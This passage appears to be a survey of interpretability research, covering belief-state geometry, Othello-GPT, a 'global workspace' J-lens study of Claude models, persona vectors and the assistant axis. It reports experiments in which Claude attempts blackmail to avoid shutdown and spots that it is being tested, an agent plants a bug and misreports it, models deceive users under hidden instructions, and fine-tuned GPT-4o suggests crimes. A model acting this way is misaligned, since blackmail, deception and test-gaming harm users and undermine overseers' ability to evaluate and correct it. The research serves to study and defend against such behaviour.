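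Gurnee and colleagues used this account to find a way to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. When the researchers inserted it into the prompt about aluminum, these heads attended to both it and the line break, and Claude no longer predicted a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

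The researchers found the curve only after using sparse features to work out where to look. Their first attempts, with probes and patching, failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They don't know how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length. But as with addition, the geometry gives a shorter description than the list of features, since one curve and a rotation replace ten features and all their interactions.

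### A map of uncertainty

Text often depends on things that the reader can't observe directly, such as what a speaker intends. A hidden Markov model is a simple mathematical version of this. It moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. A good predictor has to keep track of how likely each state is, given the tokens so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. After a token x, the updated belief is

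new belief in state j = sum over i of [belief in i × P(emit x and move to j, from i)] / P(x)

For example, one process repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. Its states are "0 next", "1 next" and "random next". An observer who starts without knowing the position in the cycle updates their beliefs as follows.

| Digits seen | 0 next | 1 next | Random next | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
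|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each row is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Three of the rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later ones. After 1, 0, 1, the observer knows that a 0 will follow the random digit.

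Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on a three-state process for which the possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A flexible enough map might produce any shape, so the researchers also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, and the pattern collapsed to a point. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%.

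A second process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's activations, taken from all layers together, closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). A transformer that represented only its next prediction would merge belief states that give the same prediction. The final layer alone did not preserve the full geometry, which the theory allows because that layer needs only the information that affects the next token.

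These were tiny models trained on artificial sequences, and extending the result to language has been slow. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how attention could do the updating. For *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers steered one language model through eight hidden states while it wrote, then trained a second on the text. A linear map could recover the second model's beliefs from its activations, though they were noisier than an ideal observer's. Much of this fit is possible without learning the order of the states, because a long enough stretch of text reveals its current state. The researchers attribute about 0.08 of R² to what the model learned about the order.

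Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so the test is harder to apply there. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 candidate groups of features in Gemma 2 9B but calls the evidence preliminary, because features can form the right shape without encoding a belief. A model might also predict well from the last few tokens alone. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this alternative as its baseline.

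### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each token named a square, and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version almost always predicted a legal move. It still did so when the researchers removed from its training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not simply memorised games.

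The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. A small neural network was wrong about 2% of the time, and a linear probe about 20%. To test whether the model uses this representation of the board, they edited the activations until the probe's output showed that a disc had changed colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could reach that board.

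The failure of linear probes seemed to be a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg resolved it in 2023 by asking the probe a different question. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let m be 1 for mine and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

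colour of the disc = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can read m directly, but it can't compute the product, so a probe for black and white fails. Linear probes for mine and yours were almost perfect, and adding or subtracting a single direction was enough to flip a disc.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that a model can predict well without a coherent map. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found valid routes to their destinations. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, but the models often treated them differently. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets that don't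 exist, some in physically impossible positions. In one model, forcing a detour on about 1% of turns reduced the share of successful routes from nearly all to about two-thirds.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets, and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different and meaningless formula, which changed with the sample of solar systems.

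These results conflict less with Othello-GPT than they seem to, partly because the training data differ. Random Othello games include many positions that a sensible player would avoid, so a model needs to track the board to predict legal moves in them. In Vafa and colleagues' tests of coherence, the Othello model trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. Taxi models trained on random walks through Manhattan also handled detours much better than those trained on efficient routes. Similarly, predicting a smooth orbit doesn't require a model to calculate any force, because it can extend the orbit from the planet's recent positions.

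The studies also test different things. Li's edits show that Othello-GPT's predictions depend on a board in its activations. They don't show that the model always treats two move lists alike when they lead to the same board, which is what Vafa's first test checks. The orbit experiment has a stricter standard, that a model rely on the true law when it learns a new task. A model can meet Li's standard without meeting the other two. The weekday circle is a similar case, since the model uses it to identify the day but does the sum elsewhere.

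### Do different models arrive at the same arrangement?

If the shapes come from the data, models trained separately on similar data should have similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues go further and argue that capable models are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. Each model's axes are arbitrary, so the researchers couldn't compare individual activations directly. They gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then counted how many of each item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the other. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

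Their theoretical argument uses the same measure of co-occurrence as the table M above. Karkada and colleagues' results therefore support part of the hypothesis, since a simple word-embedding model and a large language model arrange the months in the same way. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues gave a more practical demonstration by training a translator between the vectors that different text models assign to documents, without using any pairs of vectors known to come from the same document. Such translation would be impossible if the models' arrangements of documents had nothing in common.

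Similarity scores can also be misleading. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that some common measures rise simply because models get wider or deeper. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape between text and image models disappeared, but items still tended to have the same neighbours in both. Even full agreement would not prove that the shared arrangement is accurate, because models trained on much the same text can share its omissions and mistakes.

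## Does a language model keep a small set of concepts that it can report and reason with?

A model may be able to use a piece of information for one purpose but not for others. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line so that it can break the line in the right place, but this doesn't show that it could state the length or calculate with it. Similarly, people can describe their plans for dinner but not the muscle adjustments that keep them upright. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) claims that Claude models have a comparable division between a small, changing set of concepts that they can report and reason with and a much larger amount of processing that they can't. The paper takes the term "global workspace" from a theory about the brain.

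The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. In his theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning only when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache worked out with Jean-Pierre Changeux how neurons could do this. In their version, a stimulus that a person notices triggers "ignition", a sudden, widespread burst of activity that sustains itself, while a slightly weaker stimulus causes only a local response that soon fades. The theory is influential, though not all neuroscientists accept it.

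Philosophers call this kind of availability access consciousness and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues make claims only about access. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The other contributors are Neel Nanda and a group of four AI consciousness researchers, including Patrick Butlin and Robert Long.

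### The Jacobian lens

To find concepts that a model could report, the researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. An older method, the logit lens, takes the stream at an intermediate layer and converts it into word scores with the matrix that the model uses for this at the end. It works fairly well in late layers. In earlier layers, the direction for "spider" may differ from the one that the final matrix uses, and the logit lens often returns meaningless fragments.

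The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this difference. A slight change in the stream at one layer and position changes the final stream at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, which gives the rate at which each number in the final stream changes with each number in the earlier stream. The chain rule, which microgpt uses for training, is enough to calculate it. The researchers then take an average:

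J_ℓ = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at layer ℓ, position t)

The average covers every position t, every t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. To read the stream h at layer ℓ, they compute

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ × h))

where W is the model's own final matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. The highest scores give a short list of words. Each row of W × J_ℓ is a direction for one token, so before the rescaling, the score of "spider" is just the dot product of the stream with the "spider" direction.

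The averaging is meant to separate concepts the model could put into words in many situations from those that affect a word only in a particular one. Suppose moving the stream a little in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4 in every passage, while moving it in a second direction raises the score by 2 in half the passages and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The second direction could look like the better candidate in a single passage, but its average effect is zero.

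The J-lens also shows intermediate steps that the tuned lens can miss. The tuned lens fits a formula at each layer to predict the model's eventual output. On a prompt that requires the model to think of Mars and answer "red", it gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. (Layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth.) The J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". Nanda explains that a fitted formula can learn what usually follows from thinking about Mars, and so skip to the answer. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off those further steps.

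The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough word directions could reproduce any activation exactly. The researchers therefore allow only a few words at a time, in positive amounts:

J-space part of h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_k v_k, with every a_i ≥ 0

Here v_1 to v_k are word directions, and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all activations that such a short sum can produce. A search picks the words and amounts whose sum comes close to h, and the remainder is the part of h outside the J-space. The word directions resemble the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, but there is one per token, and they come from the Jacobian instead of a second round of training. The same numbers in the residual stream carry the parts of h inside and outside the J-space, so the J-space isn't a separate component of the network.

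### Changing "spider" to "ant"

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readout of the middle layers. To test whether Claude uses it, researchers swapped "spider" with "ant" in the stream, and Claude answered 6. If the stream contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.2 of the "ant" direction, the swap leaves 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and changes nothing at right angles to the two directions.

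The researchers repeated this with 50 prompts that each require one unspoken intermediate step. The swap moved the matching answer to the top of the model's predictions in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The method also works for plans, such as the rhyme for the end of a line. On longer calculations, the steps appear in order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 shows 21, then 42, then 49.

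One objection is that the "ant" direction might already contain a little of "6", so that the swap adds the answer directly. If so, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth, but the researchers found that the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda considers this good evidence against the objection, and against another explanation in which the model simply adds a general "Frenchness" to "capital city" to get Paris. But when he replicated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, he found the two swaps about equally effective on some prompts, so this evidence may not answer the objection in every case.

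Successful swaps show that the word directions matter, but other directions in the model might work just as well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

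The researchers then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-space part or the rest, scaled to the same size.

| Swapped along | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word direction itself | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

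Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space, because the rest of the vector had no effect when the researchers held the relevant word directions at their original values through the later layers. This is strong evidence that the model's reports come from the J-space. But it is also the result most likely to follow from how the researchers built the lens, because they chose these directions for their effect on what the model says.

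The same comparison is therefore more informative for silent reasoning. In 90 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the J-space part of the activation changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, although that part carried only 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the rest of the activation did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed. The rest therefore contributes more to reasoning than to reports, though mostly by changing the J-space later on. The J-space directions were chosen for their effect on speech, so it is surprising that they affect reasoning so much when the model never says the word.

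### One concept, several uses

In the brain theory, information in the workspace is useful because many processes can draw on it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by making the same swap, from "France" to "China", in prompts about different facts. Claude answered Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit could have changed only one answer.

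The wider test was much less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. Only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) put the expected answer first, and doubling the strength raised this to 101 (53%). Countries did best and number words worst, and the swaps failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them there along directions that don't match the words. The results don't settle which explanation is right. The France example therefore shows that concepts can be shared in this way, but it overstates how reliably they are.

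Nanda gives a reason to expect a model's components to share a direction for a concept, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves the fact that he played basketball before it has determined which fact the text will need. Many later components might use that fact, so it helps if they all read it from the same direction. Any direction could work in principle, but the components have to converge on one over many training steps. The direction that leads the model to output "basketball" is a natural choice, because some of the later components use the fact to output that word. He adds that a concept which only one circuit writes and only one other reads may not use the shared direction.

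### Tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't

The clearest evidence for a division between two kinds of processing comes from an experiment with a Spanish passage. The researchers swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" inside Claude while it read a question about the passage. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

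The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks, including the two where swapping it made no difference. So the readout, like any other record of activations, doesn't show what the model is using.

Claude apparently has a count of a line's length even when it only has to continue a text with fixed line lengths, but it brings the count into the J-space only when it has to report it or do something unusual with it. In the continuation task, no number words appeared in the J-space, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked how long the line was, number words appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the count, the replacement changed its answer from F to S.

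Instructions can also put concepts in the J-space. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although Claude wrote only the copied sentence. This control is imperfect. On some tasks, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about a concept put it there nearly as often as mentioning it, though describing the subject as irrelevant did reduce its presence.

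In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at every token across a band of layers. They left out words that the model was likely to say next, so that the removal would mainly affect unspoken concepts. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment, judge whether a sentence is grammatical and find answers in a passage. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, its accuracy fell to almost zero when they used the widest band of layers. On mathematics problems, it did much better if it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replace some of what it would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

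Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the results only partly fit that description. Performance on translation, open-ended trivia questions, summaries and sonnets also dropped sharply, to below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Trivia looks like simple recall, which the researchers elsewhere count as automatic. Most of the tasks that were little affected require the model to choose from a few options or copy from the text, while those where performance dropped require it to produce its own answer. The form of the answer may therefore matter as well as the kind of processing.

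The researchers admit that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define "automatic" as whatever a model does without it. This is workable, but it would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. The Spanish experiment is more convincing because the information and the passage stay the same and only the task changes.

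### A band of layers with limited room

The J-lens produces readable words only in part of the model. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the readouts contain abstract concepts that persist over several tokens. In the last few layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token. The change at layer 38 could in principle be a fault of the lens, which might fail to read concepts that are present in earlier layers.

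A separate experiment suggests that something does change around that depth. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country name with a blend of two countries:

blend = (1 − α) × (embedding of B) + α × (embedding of A)

With α at 0.3, for example, the blend is 30% country A. The researchers put the blended name after openings such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and gradually raised α from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from B to A. From about layer 38, it stayed close to B, then switched sharply to A at some value of α. This switch resembles the ignition that Dehaene and Naccache describe. The researchers added the measurement, which didn't use the J-lens, after the two neuroscientists pointed out that the first draft had not demonstrated ignition.

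Within this band, about 25 word directions are typically active at once, and together they explain less than 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what random directions would. These directions may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because reading a single animal name in a list activates several related words in Sonnet 4.5, including some that haven't appeared yet. If the list contains only animals, nearly all 80 of its words become active within the first few items, as if the whole group represented the category "animal". When the words are unrelated, only about six of those read so far are active at a time across all the layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list changes from animals to colours, the animal words stop being active within a few words.

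Dehaene and Naccache first thought 25 was too many, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. They now think the directions may be best understood as a single state of mind with many facets. In another test they suggested, Claude could keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, but it did the arithmetic somewhat worse. This suggests its capacity is limited, though the authors don't yet know whether the limits resemble those in people.

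In the middle layers, an MLP also responds up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens direction as to a random one. MLPs show no such amplification for the directions that individual neurons write to. The researchers also identified the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-space content from one token to another. They injected a concept such as "lightning" into the stream while Claude read a question, and asked what it noticed. Claude named the injected concept in 54% of trials. Removing the copying heads lowered this rate to 9%, while removing randomly chosen heads did not lower it. In ordinary text, removing the copying heads changed Claude's top prediction for the next token at only 5% of positions.

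### Is this a global workspace?

Butlin and colleagues separate three things that "workspace" can mean in a language model. The weakest claim is that only some of the model's concepts are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these concepts form a single set, with a limited capacity and common mechanisms for entering and leaving it. They find signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest claim is that the workspace connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them, as global workspace theory proposes for the brain. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such modules, and a transformer may not have any.

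The middle claim is the hardest to judge, because the J-lens could make separate concepts look unified. It selects directions that have a large effect on later output, so their influence is not very surprising. They could be influential for unrelated reasons, with one set serving arithmetic and another creative writing. The Spanish passage partly answers this objection, because a swap that simply pushed the model hard towards French should have disturbed the continuation too. But it doesn't show that all the concepts share one mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how a concept gets into the J-space, so there could be one way in or many.

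Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They helped create the theory, so they have some stake in its success, but they also proposed tests that it could have failed. In one, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". People can generally learn a link across a gap in time only if they are aware of it. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's ability to complete such sequences when other words separated the pair, but not when the two were adjacent.

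They also list differences from the brain. The most important is recurrence, in which later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones and keep a thought active. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, and later layers send nothing back to earlier ones. Its many layers may partly serve the same purpose, and it can also write a word and read it at the next step. It also doesn't need to keep a thought active the way a brain does, because attention can retrieve what earlier layers computed at any previous token. Some experimental transformers run the same layers several times, so they would be good for testing how much recurrence matters.

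The lens is also incomplete, since it has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is two tokens in Claude's vocabulary, so the readout contains only "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. The readout is also an unordered list, so it can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Butlin and colleagues point out that if the model has a true workspace, its units are probably concepts, with one direction for "dog" instead of separate ones for "dog", "Dog" and "chien". The J-space would then contain duplicates and miss other concepts, so estimates of its size and capacity could be too high or too low.

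Gurnee and colleagues have tried to extend the method. They had Claude write passages for which a given word would be the natural next word, averaged the activations at the end of each passage, and used the result as that word's direction. This works for longer words and names. Claude answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, but it answers "German" after the researchers swap the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven. However, the new directions sometimes skip to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and the researchers have to choose the words in advance.

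Independent checks have to use open models. Anthropic has released its code for these models, and Neuronpedia offers the lens. Nanda reports that the core claims hold up in Qwen 3.6 27B. He also found preliminary evidence that when that model reads an ambiguous sentence, Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" become active and seem to affect how it interprets the sentence. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure that the finer structural findings, such as those on capacity and broadcasting, will hold in other models, and he has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain.

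### Reading and changing what a model doesn't say

The method has practical uses even if "workspace" is the wrong word. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model writes anything, its J-space contains "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional". The model then stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. In most runs it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Its suspicion was therefore only part of the reason it behaved well, but the original test alone would have been more reassuring than it should have been.

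As Gurnee and colleagues note, a clean readout does not prove that a model has no harmful plan. Claude breaks lines correctly without any number in its J-space, and a well-practised form of deception might bypass the J-space in the same way. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what to investigate, but with many false alarms and omissions.

The workspace account also predicts that if a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, training that changes what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to speak. The researchers took 10,000 partly finished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations relevant to the task. They did not train it on how to finish the tasks.

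They then tested Haiku on cases in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one to report. The prompt asked Haiku to write a progress summary but not to reflect. On a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had also become more active in its J-space. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the score back to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model.

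In a second test, hidden instructions told Haiku to deceive a user. Training lowered its deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions raised it only to 0.23. Removing them also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so the first test gives much better evidence that the trained concepts caused the improvement. Both results support the link between what a model could say and what it does, without depending on the comparison with the brain.

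### Access without a verdict on experience

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of feeling when a prompt asks it to describe its stream of consciousness. With the most active J-space directions removed from a few layers, it still wrote fluently, but in a flat, mechanical way. The same thing happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so we would expect this result whether or not Claude has any experience of its own.

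The commentators draw different conclusions because they disagree about what consciousness is. Dehaene and Naccache believe that once science explains access in enough detail, nothing about experience will be left to explain. On their view, Claude has many of the ingredients of consciousness, though they stress that it has no body, no lasting memory of past conversations and probably no sense of a continuous self. Butlin and colleagues think the results should make people somewhat more willing to believe that language models have experiences, but remain highly uncertain. They point out that scientists developed global workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in humans. Such comparisons can't reveal a condition that both kinds of processing meet, such as taking place in a living brain, so the theory could be right about people and still omit a requirement for consciousness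 that language models don't meet.

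## Is there a stable character in the network?

People who use Claude or ChatGPT meet much the same polite, helpful character in every conversation. The underlying network learned to predict text written by millions of authors, so it isn't obvious why it should have a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. In pre-training, the long first stage of next-token prediction, a model learns to imitate many characters because text is full of them. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant.

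### Why a text predictor would model characters

A base model has had only pre-training. In a story by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda wants a job reference from David. David secretly wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To predict this turn, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A base model can also act as a rough assistant. If the prompt looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Post-training makes such replies even more likely.

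Marks and colleagues treat every training example as evidence about what sort of character is speaking. One can write the idea as Bayes' rule, for a model trained on code with hidden security flaws:

new odds of a saboteur = old odds × P(flawed code | saboteur) / P(flawed code | honest programmer)

If the odds that a programmer is a saboteur start at 1 to 1,000, and a saboteur is ten times as likely as an honest programmer to write flawed code that nobody requested, three examples of such code bring the odds to even. If the user asked for flawed code, an honest programmer would be about as likely to write it as a saboteur, so the odds would stay about the same. Training follows this pattern, although gradient descent isn't literally Bayesian. Models trained on flawed code that nobody requested start to produce text expressing a wish to harm people, while models trained on the same code with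 a prompt requesting it do not.

The Assistant also has traits that its developers had no reason to train. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Both responses suggest that the model draws on characters in its training data. Researchers have to look at activations to find out whether the Assistant shares internal representations with those characters.

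### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reuses the method and sets out the recipe. One system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) asks for the trait, and another tells the model to avoid it. The researchers average the residual stream over the responses to each and subtract:

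persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

Researchers assume the trait when they write the contrast prompts. Subtraction gives a direction for any two sets of responses, so the existence of a "sycophancy vector" is not evidence of how the model is organised. That evidence has to come from what the vector does outside those prompts. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues could use their vectors to detect changes in a model's behaviour after further training. This is more informative than steering alone, because the change came from training rather than from a prompt naming the trait.

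Steering has a particular weakness as evidence. For a small push at one layer, the effect on the output is approximately

change in output = α × J × v

where v is the persona vector, α is the strength and J is a Jacobian, the same kind of table of effects that the J-lens uses. If some other direction w has no effect on the output, then J × w is zero, and v + w steers exactly as well as v. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves from this that infinitely many different vectors can have the same effect. A vector that makes a model sycophantic is therefore not necessarily the one the model itself uses.

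Contrast prompts can also miss a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes an audit of 53 traits in open models. Some behaviours that appeared as ordinary persona directions in one model acted more like safety rules in another, and the researchers had to go beyond the standard prompts to recover them. So a model that resists playing an evil character may still be able to act like one.

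### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues looked for structure across many characters instead of one trait at a time. They asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, from debugger and consultant to ghost and leviathan. They used five system prompts and 240 questions for each role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model checked which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a vector for each role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

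In all three models, the main direction had roles such as evaluator and reviewer at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The roles' positions on it correlated above 0.92 between any two models. The researchers later placed the default Assistant's activations on this direction, where they lay only 3% of the range from one end. On the other main directions, they were at least 27% from either end.

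The researchers chose the roles, but the analysis used no information about which ones resemble an assistant, so this ordering is a discovery. But the analysis included separate vectors for answers in which the model played a role while still calling itself an AI, so the main direction may partly reflect how completely the model had stopped identifying as an AI.

The axis that the researchers used in their experiments is a contrast they constructed:

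assistant axis = mean activation as the Assistant − mean of the vectors for fully played roles

The axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction in the middle layer of each model. Gemma's base model gave nearly the same main directions, although it was reading answers that the post-trained model had written. Steering base models along the axis made continuations of "My job is to" describe helpers such as therapists and consultants more often, and a religious purpose less often. Both results suggest that post-training builds on characters the model already had.

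Steering a model away from the Assistant makes it more likely to fully adopt a role. When Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally said Qwen. When steered, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

To see whether models leave the Assistant region without such interference, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or were about whether AI is conscious. In one conversation where the user's family was worried about them, Qwen ended up calling the user a pioneer of "the new kind of mind".

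The measurements only loosely fit the gradual loss of character that "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of the model's next position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but little of the change from its previous position (R² of 0.10). A series of ordinary how-to questions also returned Qwen to the Assistant region after a prompt had made it act as a broker of inside information. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs.

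Distance from the Assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis doesn't identify which character has replaced the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a chosen minimum, they replace the activation h by

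new h = h + v × max(τ − h · v, 0)

With τ at 4, an activation that measures 1 along the axis moves up to 4, and one that measures 6 stays at 6. Capping activations this way in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the best settings using the same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit. Still, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion when the researchers replayed that conversation.

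### A harmful persona after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on flawed code changed its general behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from wrong advice about health, law and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

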